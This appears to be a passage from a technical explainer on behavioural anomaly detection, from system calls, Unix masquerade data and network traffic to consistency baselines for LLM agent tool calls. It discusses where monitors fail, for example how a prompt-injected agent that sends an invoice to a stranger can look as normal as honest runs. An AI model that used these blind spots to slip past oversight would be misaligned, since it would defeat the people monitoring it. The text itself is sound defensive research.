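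Tan and Maxion demonstrated this with random data. They generated streams of 100,000 and 500,000 symbols, choosing each symbol with equal probability from a set of 53, the largest number of different calls in the New Mexico data. They rounded the shorter length up from about 98,000 calls, the size of Lee and Xiang's largest set of traces, and chose the longer one arbitrarily to have a much bigger stream for comparison. No method can predict such streams, and their true conditional entropy is log2(53), or 5.73 bits, at every sequence length. Yet the measured value fell to zero at length six, in a curve that strongly resembled Lee and Xiang's.

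The arithmetic for the shorter stream explains why. The last column gives the conditional entropy that the formula should produce on average:

| Sequence length | Possible prefixes | Average occurrences of each | Measured conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 1,887 | 5.7 bits |
| 3 | 2,809 | 36 | 4.6 bits |
| 4 | 148,877 | 0.67 | 0.6 bits |
| 5 | 7.9 million | 0.013 | 0.01 bits |
| 6 | 418 million | 0.0002 | under 0.001 bits |

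Real system calls are much more repetitive than this, so the problem appears at greater lengths. But some of Lee and Xiang's data sets were far smaller than 100,000 calls, including one of only 293 and another of 818. In sets that small, a very low conditional entropy at length 19 means little. Tan and Maxion doubted that conditional entropy was a suitable way to choose a sequence length, even for probabilistic detectors, though they did not claim to have settled the question.

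Splitting data too finely has the same effect. If a company kept a separate baseline for every request its agent had received, each baseline would hold one trace and have an entropy of 0, but none would help with the next request.

Testing on fresh data reveals memorisation. A model that had memorised the random stream at length six would make almost no errors on that stream. In a second random stream, only about one prefix in 4,200 would match one it had memorised, and even then it would predict the next symbol correctly only one time in 53. For a program that really is regular, errors stay low on both the training data and fresh data. The held-back traces are therefore better evidence that sendmail is regular than the falling entropy curve is. RIPPER's predictions remained accurate on normal runs it had not seen, which would not have happened if it had only memorised the training data.

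The formulas express the same point. The average number of bits needed to record fresh events with a code based on the training data is the conditional entropy of the fresh data plus the relative conditional entropy:

Σ p(x, y) · log2(1/q(x | y)) = H(X | Y) + D.

In the earlier example, the three reads and one send after a search have an entropy of 0.81 bits, and D is 0.19 bits. The sum is 1 bit, as it should be for a model that gives reads and sends equal probability. For the memorised random stream, the measured entropy is close to 0 but D is infinite, because the model gives a probability of 0 to almost everything that happens next.

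A single unseen event makes D infinite, so it is often more practical to count unseen patterns directly, as Wressnegger and colleagues did. They also point out that a curve can level off even when the data is unsuitable for anomaly detection. In their JavaScript record, the share of unseen sequences stopped falling with more training at 5–10%, which they judged made anomaly detection very difficult. New patterns also add up over a trace, as false alerts on single tool calls do over a session. If 5% of patterns are new and occur independently, about 92% of traces with 50 patterns contain at least one.

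### Attacks that fit regular behaviour

Departures from regular behaviour are easy to see, but an attack may not cause one. If the office agent always searches, reads and sends, in that order, the conditional entropy of its tool calls is 0, even on fresh data. The attack from the opening section changes only the address the invoice goes to, so the entropy stays at 0.

Tan and Maxion found a similar limit when they investigated why stide seemed to need sequences of at least six calls. With shorter windows, it missed one run of the decode attack on sendmail, because the shortest sequence in that run that was absent from normal sendmail traces was six calls long. They therefore traced the minimum to the attack, although conditional entropy suggested that it came from the regularity of normal behaviour.

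They checked this on artificial data. The training stream had a million symbols, 98% of which repeated the numbers 1 to 8 in order, so its conditional entropy was very low. They inserted new sequences of two to nine symbols, built from shorter pieces that appeared rarely in training. Stide found each one only when its window was at least as long as the inserted sequence. A probabilistic detector found them with every window length from 2 to 15.

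The normal data were equally regular in all of these tests, so no measurement of them could have shown which window length stide needed. Another group, using different attacks, had been surprised to find that a length of two worked as well as six.

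## Human users and network traffic: normal behaviour that kept changing

Sendmail's code limited what it could do next, and its job hardly varied from one message to another. People using computers have no such limits, and they learn new commands, change roles and take on projects that need unfamiliar tools. A network carries the combined activity of everyone connected to it. Researchers built baselines for both users and networks, but the results were much worse than for sendmail.

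### Telling one user from another

The best-known test on people used Unix commands. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, wanted to detect masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account. They recorded the first 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users, over a few days for some and several months for others. For privacy, they kept only the command names, not the arguments.

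They chose 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as intruders. They divided each target's record into 150 blocks of 100 commands, kept the first 50 blocks for training, and inserted blocks from the intruders among the rest. A new intruder had a 1% chance of appearing at each block and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for the next. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up just under 5% of the test data. The researchers running the detectors did not know how many intrusions there were or where.

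The inserted commands were other people's ordinary work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, because a real intruder would probably do something stranger. The experiment therefore tests whether a detector can tell one person's normal behaviour from another's.

It became the standard test, and *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo) collected the results of later attempts. The first six detectors below come from the original study.

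| Detector | What it looks at | Intruder blocks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user and rare among all users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | The ten previous commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | How well new commands compress alongside old ones | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-Match | Similarity to past runs of ten commands | 36.8% | 3.7% |
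| IPAM | Whether the next command is among four predicted ones | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Naive Bayes with updating | How often this user and others use each command | 61.5% | 1.3% |
| Semi-global alignment | How well new commands line up with old ones | 75.8% | 7.7% |
| Eigen co-occurrence matrix | Which commands occur near each other | 72.0% | 2.5% |
| Naive Bayes with EM | Command frequencies, with earlier scores revised later | 75.0% | 1.3% |

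Four of the original six detectors were meant to keep false alarms to 1%, and none did. When Schonlau and colleagues varied the thresholds afterwards, the best detectors missed about 70% of intruder blocks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 30% at 5%.

A detector's results can depend heavily on how it describes behaviour. In one intrusion, the intruder kept repeating the commands sed, ln and sh. The account's owner had used all three, but had never gone from sed to ln or from ln to sh. Detectors that used command order gave these blocks of commands high scores, while the others gave them lower scores than before.

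The best detector in the table caught 75% of intrusions with 1.3% false alarms, which looks respectable partly because the test contains so many intrusions. If one block in 10,000 came from an intruder, only about 0.6% of its alarms would be genuine. *Comparative evaluation of different classification techniques for masquerade attack detection* (Elmasry, Akbulut and Zaim, 2020) still described high accuracy with few false alarms as "a big challenge".

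Part of the problem was the data. Ben Salem and colleagues point out that nobody knows what jobs the users did, and that the recording software logged commands in the order they finished, not the order users typed them, which may have hurt the detectors that relied on order. The data also left out the commands' arguments, which might have helped. In a different data set that included arguments, using them raised the detection rate by more than 15% and false alarms by about 21%, but improved the overall trade-off.

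### Why a new project looks like an intruder

Almost half of the different commands in Schonlau's training data had only one user. Such distinctive commands help to identify people, but they also make someone who changes habits look like a different person.

The naive Bayes detector shows how this happens. Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, borrowed it from programs that sort documents by topic. It estimates the probability that user u will type command c as

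P(c, u) = (n + 0.01) / (N + 0.01 × A),

where n is the number of times the user typed that command in training, N is the length of the training record (5,000 commands) and A is the number of different commands in the data. The small constant gives commands the user has never typed a probability slightly above zero. The detector makes a similar estimate for everyone else, multiplies the probabilities for all the commands in a block, and compares the two products.

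Suppose there are 800 different commands, and a programmer starts a project that needs a tool she has never run. Her estimated probability of using it is 0.01/5,008, or about two in a million. If her colleagues run it once in every thousand commands, each use multiplies the odds that the block is theirs rather than hers by about 500. Two uses multiply the odds by about 250,000. Her usual commands lower those odds, but she may type fewer of them while she works on the new project.

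Updating her profile would fix this quickly. After a block with ten uses of the tool, her estimated probability of using it would be about two in a thousand, twice her colleagues' rate. But a cautious detector learns only from blocks it has accepted as normal. It rejects this block because the tool is new, so the tool never enters her profile.

Something similar happened to User 10 in the Schonlau data. Long stretches of this user's later work bore no resemblance to the training data. Updating, combined with the comparison to other users, removed many false alarms elsewhere, but the problem persisted for User 10 because the new behaviour was common among the other users and the detector attributed it to them.

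Maxion and Townsend also ran a second experiment, in which each of the 50 users acted as an intruder against all the others. They traced most of its false alarms to drift. Four users, including User 10, produced 60% of them.

Cautious updating can make a detector worse. The compression detector in the original study left high-scoring blocks out of its updates to avoid learning from an intruder. The average score of the remaining data fell, and the threshold fell with it, until the detector flagged normal variation as an intrusion. Both that detector and Sequence-Match did better with no updating.

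Some accounts were nearly as predictable as sendmail. User 30 used only five commands, three of which made up 99.6% of the training data, and the detector caught all 2,450 intruder blocks. Two of those three, rshd and rdistd, normally run at the request of another computer, so much of this activity was probably automated. User 12 was at the other extreme, with habits close to the group average, and the detector accepted as normal 60% of the intruder blocks tested against that account.

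Work by Nguyen, Reiher and Kuenning, described by Ben Salem and colleagues, also shows the difference between people and programs. About 92% of the programs that Nguyen and colleagues studied started only a fixed set of other programs, which made departures easy to spot. Their method did not work for detecting malicious insiders on laptops, because activity there varied too much and the users kept no fixed working hours.

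### The assumptions behind network detectors

Denning had proposed her model for a single computer. Gates and Taylor objected that researchers then applied its assumptions to networks almost unchanged. They questioned nine assumptions in all, including these six:

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| Attacks look abnormal | Traffic varies enough for attackers to hide in it |
| Attacks are rare | Automated scanning never stops; one estimate put intrusion attempts at 25 billion a day across the internet |
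| Abnormal traffic is malicious | Faulty equipment, unusual software and sudden crowds of visitors also cause anomalies |
| Clean training data exist | Live traffic contains scans and worms, which become part of the baseline |
| Traffic is static | It changes constantly, and no site is typical |
| False-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | Even 1% can mean thousands of alerts a day |

To get clean data from live traffic, researchers would need a reliable way to recognise attacks, which is what they are trying to build. One group kept only the patterns that recurred on three different days because it expected attacks not to last that long, but scanning can go on every day. Researchers who cleaned live traffic for another detector reported that it took a great deal of screening.

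Many researchers used the simulated traffic from the DARPA tests instead of real traffic. It came with labelled attacks, but it had too little variety and too few harmless anomalies. Properties that vary widely on real networks, such as the range of addresses contacting a site, stayed within narrow limits. A baseline therefore settles more easily on this simulated traffic than on real traffic.

Gates and Taylor also give the detection rates that went with the false-alarm rates mentioned earlier, along with results for another detector, LERAD:

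| Detector and data | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, one day of simulated training traffic | 99% | 4% |
| Clustering, simulated test traffic from 1999 | 99.9% | 14% |
| Decision tree on a single computer | 88.1% | 4.6% |
| LERAD, simulated traffic | 64% | 10 a day |
| LERAD, a university's traffic | 40% | 10 a day |

LERAD learns rules for normal traffic and looks for rare events that break them. When allowed ten false alarms a day on each, it caught far fewer attacks in real university traffic than in simulated traffic, although the university data contained only a few known attacks. The clustering results are hard to translate into a daily workload because Gates and Taylor could not tell whether the 4% and 14% referred to packets (the small units in which networks carry data), whole sessions or something else.

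### What an anomaly means

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning worked well in other fields but network operators rarely used it to find attacks. They thought detecting attacks was a different kind of task. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, then decides which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal traffic and has to recognise attacks unlike any it has seen. The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that these examples cover everything normal, so anything outside them must be abnormal.

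Errors are also more harmful in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. If an online shop recommends a book that a customer doesn't want, the customer ignores it. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can cause serious damage. An intrusion detector can therefore make far fewer mistakes of either kind than a recommender can before it stops being useful.

Even a correct anomaly report may be of little use, because an operator needs to know what the activity means and the detector finds only that it is unusual. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. An analyst who received an alert about User 10, for example, would learn only that the commands had changed, which could be due to a stolen password or a new assignment. To find out which, the analyst would have to ask User 10 or check what work User 10 was supposed to be doing.

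Whether traffic counts as an attack also depends on local rules. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer file sharing, which a military site might forbid and a university allow. A detector cannot learn either network's policy from its traffic, however much training data it has. Gates and Taylor also doubt that overworked administrators have the time or interest to investigate unknown anomalies when they already have plenty of known threats to deal with.

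Sommer and Paxson pointed out that even basic properties of one network's traffic, such as the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications, can vary enormously over seconds or hours. Popular software and new services also change the mix. Because large departures from the average happen all day, a detector cannot treat every one as suspicious.

### Narrowing the question

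Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to narrow the scope of machine learning in intrusion detection rather than abandon it. Researchers should decide which attacks they want to find, in what setting, and why particular features of the data should reveal them. They should also examine individual alerts and misses to understand what the detector has actually learned. Four years earlier, Gates and Taylor had similarly recommended choosing the malicious activities first and then working out which of their characteristics might look anomalous.

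Ben Salem and colleagues describe ELICIT, a system that took this approach to detecting insiders who read information they have no need to know. A baseline of general behaviour is poorly suited to detecting these people, because they use their own accounts and may behave normally in most respects. ELICIT looked for specific actions: searching for sensitive terms, printing on a distant printer, browsing unusually, or retrieving documents from outside the person's circle of colleagues. It had 76 detectors for such actions and combined their alerts into one score for each person.

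An alert that someone has sent a document to a printer three floors away is easier to judge than an alert that "behaviour has changed". But someone has to choose the 76 things ELICIT looks for, and experts also set the thresholds. The system suits only organisations with a formal policy on who needs to know what. Its designers tested it on five staged scenarios that each lasted less than a day, although real insiders can operate for years.

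### Recovering stability by aggregation

Sommer and Paxson also discussed aggregation, which means measuring totals or averages over longer periods. Traffic that is unpredictable from minute to minute is often much steadier over hours, days or weeks.

Suppose a server receives an average of 100 requests a minute, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 50. If the minutes are independent, the total for an hour averages 6,000 and has a standard deviation of 50 × √60, or about 387. The standard deviation is 50% of the average for a single minute but only about 6.5% for an hour. Real traffic comes in bursts that last longer than a minute, so it smooths out more slowly over longer periods.

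Adding up traffic over longer periods makes slow, persistent attacks easier to detect but brief ones harder. Suppose an attacker adds 20 requests a minute for an hour. That is only 0.4 standard deviations in any single minute, too little to notice, but the hourly total rises by 1,200 requests, or 3.1 standard deviations, which stands out. If the attacker instead sends 100 extra requests in one minute and then stops, the burst is 2 standard deviations above the average for that minute but less than 0.3 above the average for the hour.

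The same trade-off appeared with people. Schonlau and colleagues found that blocks of 500 and 1,000 commands made users somewhat easier to tell apart. When Maxion and Townsend cut the blocks from 100 commands to 10, the share of intruder blocks caught fell from 61.5% to 50.4%, and false alarms rose from 1.3% to 2.1%. Yet they thought a sensible masquerader would need far fewer than 100 commands. An office agent's monthly email total might likewise be steady, and one invoice sent to a stranger would hardly change it.

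### Where anomaly detection stayed in use

Credit card companies have profiled their customers' spending for decades. Ben Salem and colleagues explain that a thief who steals a card number does not learn what its owner usually buys, how often or from whom, so fraudulent purchases are fairly easy to detect. The behaviour being profiled is also narrow, since a card can do little except pay for things. The semantic gap is easy to close because the bank can ask the customer whether a purchase was genuine.

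The strongest recent claim for anomaly detection in a large organisation comes from Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a deep-learning system that the company has used against insider threats since 2018. The system judges actions in context, and its reported false-positive rate is below 0.01%, and as low as 0.0003% for single events, such as someone opening a sensitive document without a legitimate reason. At the lower rate, a million harmless events would produce about three false alerts.

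These are the developers' own figures, and a low false-positive rate does not show how many insiders the system misses. But the figures suggest that a detector can be usable in a workforce whose behaviour keeps changing, if it judges each action in context. Kantchelian and colleagues also say they know of no other proposed anomaly detector for insider risk with a false-positive rate low enough for a large company.

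## The same agent given the same task ten times

A researcher can measure an agent's within-task variability directly by giving it exactly the same task repeatedly. This was not possible with Schonlau's users, who could not repeat the same week, so nobody could tell how much of the variation in their behaviour came from their work.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, producing 1,140 traces. The agents had ten tools for contacts, email, a calendar, a product list, sums, weather and notes. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so any difference between two runs came from the model.

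Fifteen of the tasks had clear instructions, such as finding Alice's email address and telling her that a meeting had moved. The other four were deliberately vague. One read "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

The results depend on a setting called temperature. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and picks a token at random using these new probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to looking Alice up by name and 30% to searching the whole contact list. It looks her up by name in 70% of runs at temperature 1.0 and in 84% at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Yagubyan used 1.0, the default for most providers, to measure agents as companies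 normally run them.

### Measuring how alike two runs are

Yagubyan used two main measures. Tool sequence similarity compares only the names of the tools, in order. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer trace.

Argument consistency compares what the agent passed to each tool. It lines up the first call of one run with the first call of the other, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair of calls it calculates

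consistency = arguments in common / all different arguments in the two calls,

and then averages over the steps that both runs reached. Ten runs of a task give 45 pairs of runs to average over.

Here are three invented runs of the task about Alice:

| Run | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| A | Get contact: "Alice" | Send email: to Alice, subject "Meeting update", text "Meeting moved to 3pm tomorrow" |
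| B | Get contact: "Alice" | Send email: to Alice, subject "New meeting time", same text |
| C | Get contact: "Alice" | Send email: to a stranger, subject "Meeting update", same text |

A and B use the same tools in the same order, so their tool sequence similarity is 1. Their first calls have identical arguments and score 1. Their second calls have the same recipient and text but different subjects, so they share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5. The argument consistency of the two runs is therefore 0.75.

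Suppose another run searches the contact list first and then makes the same two calls as A. One insertion in a three-call trace gives a similarity of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. But argument consistency falls to 0, because the extra call pushes the others back one place and the measure compares a search with a lookup, and a lookup with an email. Yagubyan acknowledged that this measure mixes differences in arguments with differences in tool order.

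### What stayed the same and what varied

Across all models and tasks, tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but varied more in the arguments they gave them. Their final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

A similarity of 0.87 leaves room for a lot of variation. If eight of ten runs made the same three calls and the other two both left out the same call, the average similarity would be 0.88, even though a fifth of the runs departed from the usual sequence.

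| Model | Tool sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Vague instructions made the agents less consistent. Tool sequence similarity was 0.79 on the four vague tasks and 0.89 on the others, while argument consistency was 0.52 and 0.72. Yagubyan concluded that clearer instructions would improve consistency more than a change of model would, but this conclusion relies on comparing two effects measured on different statistical scales. On a common scale, vagueness and the choice of model each account for about 8% of the differences in argument consistency, though the effect of the model could be due to chance. For tool order,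 vagueness accounts for about 5% and the model for 15%, largely because Llama varied much more than the other models.

New tasks add more tool sequences to a baseline than repeated runs of the same task do. Ten runs of one task produced between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences on average, depending on the model. Yagubyan also listed the minimum tools each task needs, and the 19 tasks have 16 different lists. Nearly every new task therefore needed a new sequence, while nine more runs of the same task usually added only one or two. Yagubyan chose the tasks for their variety, so ordinary office work would probably repeat itself more. Even so, the task seems to explain much more of the variation in tool order than chance does.

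Ten runs are too few to show that behaviour has settled, even for one task. If an agent took a different route in one run out of four, all ten runs would still follow the usual route about 6% of the time. That rate is far higher than the one unfamiliar honest session in about 11,000 allowed in the earlier calculation.

### Which differences go with failure

Yagubyan also scored every run as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. When the ten runs had a tool sequence similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when similarity was low. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with success. Agents could word a search differently or rephrase a message and still complete the task.

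The scoring rules account for some of this. A run had to use certain tools to count as correct, so leaving one out both lowered its similarity and made it wrong. The rules also checked the most important arguments, so a run that sent Alice's message to someone else would have failed. The harmless variation was therefore mostly in arguments that the rules did not check closely.

This is a problem for a security monitor, because an attack may change only an argument. Run C sends Alice's message to a stranger, but its argument consistency with run A is 0.75, the same as run B's, because each changes one argument out of three. Honest runs in the experiment averaged only 0.69, so a monitor that flagged low consistency would rate this attack as more normal than the average honest run. To catch the attack, the monitor would have to check the recipient separately from the subject and the text.

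### Comparing actions by their meaning

Another approach is to ask whether two actions amount to the same thing. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), a group at the software company SAP, start two runs from the same point and use a language model to compare their actions at each step. The difference d is 0 if the two actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The total for a pair of runs is

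d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …,

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Recursive semantic divergence is the average of this total over many pairs of runs. Abichandani and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate it from the conversation so far, which avoids having to run the agent again at every step.

In their example, one run books a hotel and then a flight, and another books the flight first. The first two steps count as contradictions and the final confirmations as equivalent. With γ at 0.8, the value they used in training, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, even though both runs end with the same bookings.

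The judging model also labelled actions contradictory in 93.9% of the 343 pairs in which two runs called the same tool with different arguments. That label makes sense when an agent books a flight for the wrong date, but Yagubyan's results suggest that many argument differences don't matter. If the judge treated a new subject line as strictly as a new recipient, runs B and C would still look equally different from A.

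Abichandani and colleagues tested small models from the Qwen family, running each of eight tasks per benchmark eight times. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a divergence of 0.873 on airline customer service and 0.672 on a more general set of tasks. Training it to be consistent cut divergence on the general tasks to 0.317 but left it almost unchanged on airline customer service, at 0.875. On one airline task, the trained model varied less but failed more often, and its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

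### Checking only the first two calls

When runs differed in Yagubyan's experiment, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore proposed a lightweight monitor. A company would run its agent several times on each type of task to establish a reference trace, then compare the first two calls of every later run with it. The company would send any run that differed to a person for review, or restart it.

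The 60% figure is less informative than it sounds because the traces were short. Easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and hard ones 3.0. If the first difference were equally likely at each step of a three-call trace, 67% of first differences would fall in the first two steps.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, supplies figures for testing the proposal. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents had only three tools, to search for titles, retrieve a text and give the final answer. Yagubyan had cited an earlier version of this work by Mehta and two colleagues, which found 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences in ten runs. The revised range is 2.3 to 4.2:

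| Model | Different sequences in ten runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% |

On a subset of 100 questions, Mehta also measured how often two runs agreed at each step. At the second step, agreement was 74% for Claude and 27% for Llama. A monitor that used a single earlier run as its reference would flag about 26% of legitimate Claude runs and 73% of legitimate Llama runs. At 100,000 sessions a day, that would mean about 26,000 false alerts even for Claude. Storing every opening seen so far would reduce the number of false alerts, but the monitor would then accept a wider range of openings.

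Early differences also predicted failure poorly. Mehta tested whether agreement at the second step could separate the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. Across the four models, agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences across whole runs were more informative. Models answered 82–87% of questions correctly when they used at most two sequences, but only 41–65% when they used four or more. Much of that gap came from the difficulty of the questions, and for Claude the link disappeared once Mehta adjusted for difficulty.

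Yagubyan's monitor, like any task-conditional baseline, also requires the task to be identified. In the experiment every task had a number, but an office agent receives requests in ordinary language. There may be several good ways to start on a vague request, and a monitor with a single reference would flag all but one as suspicious.

A departure from the reference isn't necessarily an attack either. Neither experiment included any attacks, so the results concern reliability. The monitor checks only the first two calls, so it would miss the invoice attack from the opening section, where only the third call is abnormal. An instruction planted in a document can't affect the agent until the agent has read it, and by then those two calls may be over.

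### Longer tasks and more powerful tools

The newest model Yagubyan tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and none of the tasks needed more than a handful of different tools. Both factors may have contributed to the consistency of tool order. In real use, a mailbox search would also return different results from one day to the next.

Mehta repeated the comparison on 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues in open-source projects, with five runs per model. This time the agents had only bash, a program that runs typed commands, so the tool sequence in every trace is just "bash" repeated. A baseline of tool names would settle immediately but exclude nothing, because only the arguments show what the agent does.

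The runs also became much longer, averaging 53 steps for Claude and 82 for Gemini. The standard deviation between runs was roughly 9 steps for Claude, about 18% of its average, and roughly 38 steps for Gemini, about 47% of its average. Across the four models, questions with longer traces had also produced more distinct sequences, as one would expect if each step is another chance to diverge.

For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark. They tested three models in twelve set-ups and ran each of the 500 tasks ten times per set-up. An average run made about 31 tool calls. Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the trace.

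In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". Both next used the same command-line tool to look for a piece of code, but the first searched one file and the second a whole directory. The first run put its correction in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Tool order could not have distinguished the runs at that point, and the difference in arguments was not harmless. Yagubyan's finding about arguments may not hold for general-purpose tools.

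Both of these runs used a temperature of 0, which in theory should have made them identical. But small rounding differences arise in the calculations, depending for instance on how many other requests the server is handling. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 delayed divergence but did not prevent it. It could also make an agent worse, as with the model DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at 0.

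Low temperature makes agents more consistent on short tasks than on long ones. In a small test of 20 questions with five runs each, Mehta found that at a temperature of 0, Claude and Gemini used the same sequence in all five runs of each question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 2.3. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini at first gave the same sequence in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. A baseline built under one configuration may therefore be far too narrow for the same model under another.

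The best evidence for models released in 2026 comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five times on each task. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, calculations or reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks.

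Rabanser and colleagues measured tool order with the same formula as Yagubyan, and separately compared how often each run used each kind of action. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied considerably in the order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". A measure that ignores order will normally give higher values, but the gap was substantial. Yagubyan's agents had kept to a steadier order on short office tasks. In Rabanser's study, behaviour was generally more consistent in customer service, where the tools are more structured, than in GAIA.

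Newer models were not clearly more predictable. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggested that this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. If they are right, baselines could become harder to build as models improve.

Most other repeated tests from 2026 record results, not the steps that led to them. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its evaluation of coding agents three times on Anthropic models and GPT 5.6, but only to measure the spread of their scores. The results of other tests still vary a good deal:

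| Test | Repeated runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| *WatchPoint* (2026), web development | Two, at temperature 0 | 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail |
| *AgentLens* (2026), coding with GLM-5.1 | Five | 16 of 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others |
| *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an expense claim in office software | Three | One model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.10 |

An agent that gets a different result has usually acted differently, but it may also reach the same result in different ways. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour by comparing ten runs of the same coding task on the same files. The run that used the most input text typically used about 2.5 times as much as the run that used the least, and the number of files the agent read varied even more. If a monitor used the number of files opened as a sign of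 data theft, its normal range would have to allow for that much variation within a single task.

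## Agents given tasks the detector has never seen

Repeating one task shows how much an agent varies by chance. To see how much the task itself matters, a researcher can train a detector on some tasks and test it on others. Zavrak (2026) did this in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, using recorded sessions from agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard.

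The main data came from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools. The tasks involve calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Eight language models carried them out without interference, which produced 605 benign sessions. Another 3,797 sessions contained an attack. In 82% of these, the attacker altered both the arguments sent to a tool and the response it returned. The attacker altered only the response in 11% and only the arguments in 7%. An attacker might swap one file path for another, or change the result of a safety check from "true" to "false".

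Zavrak described each tool call in two ways:

- Metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number computed from the arguments. Identical arguments always give the same number, but the number reveals nothing about what they mean.
- Content: the text of the arguments and of the response, each converted by a small language model into a list of 384 numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

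### Random and task-disjoint splits

Zavrak scored the detectors mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three benign sessions score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two attacked ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The attacked session has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

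Zavrak then divided the sessions into training and test data in two ways. The usual random split assigns 70% of the sessions to training, 10% to deciding when training should stop, and 20% to testing. RAS-Eval has about 55 sessions per task, so a typical test session has nearly 40 others from the same task in the training data. The task-disjoint split divides whole tasks rather than sessions in the same proportions, so the detector trains on sessions from 56 tasks and is tested on sessions from 16 tasks it has never seen.

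| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

When the detector used metadata, it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on new tasks. It put 10% of pairs in the wrong order on the random split and 36% on the task-disjoint split. It lost much less of its advantage with content features, where the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from under 1% to 11%.

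The 0.640 is an average over three splits with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the result depended heavily on which tasks Zavrak held out. Zavrak also attributes this figure to one neural network in one part of the paper and a different one in another, so the exact size of the drop is a little uncertain.

### Learning the task instead of the attack

A detector can get a high score on a random split without learning anything about attacks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one that uses calendar tools and one that uses file tools. The calendar task has 90 attacked sessions and 10 benign ones, and the file task has 10 attacked and 90 benign. A detector that gives every calendar session a high score and every file session a low one will have an AUROC of

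0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90.

The first term covers pairs in which the attack comes from the calendar task and the benign session from the file task. The second covers pairs from the same task, which get equal scores. This detector has learned only which tools belong to which task, so on a third task with different tools it would have no basis for a score and its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

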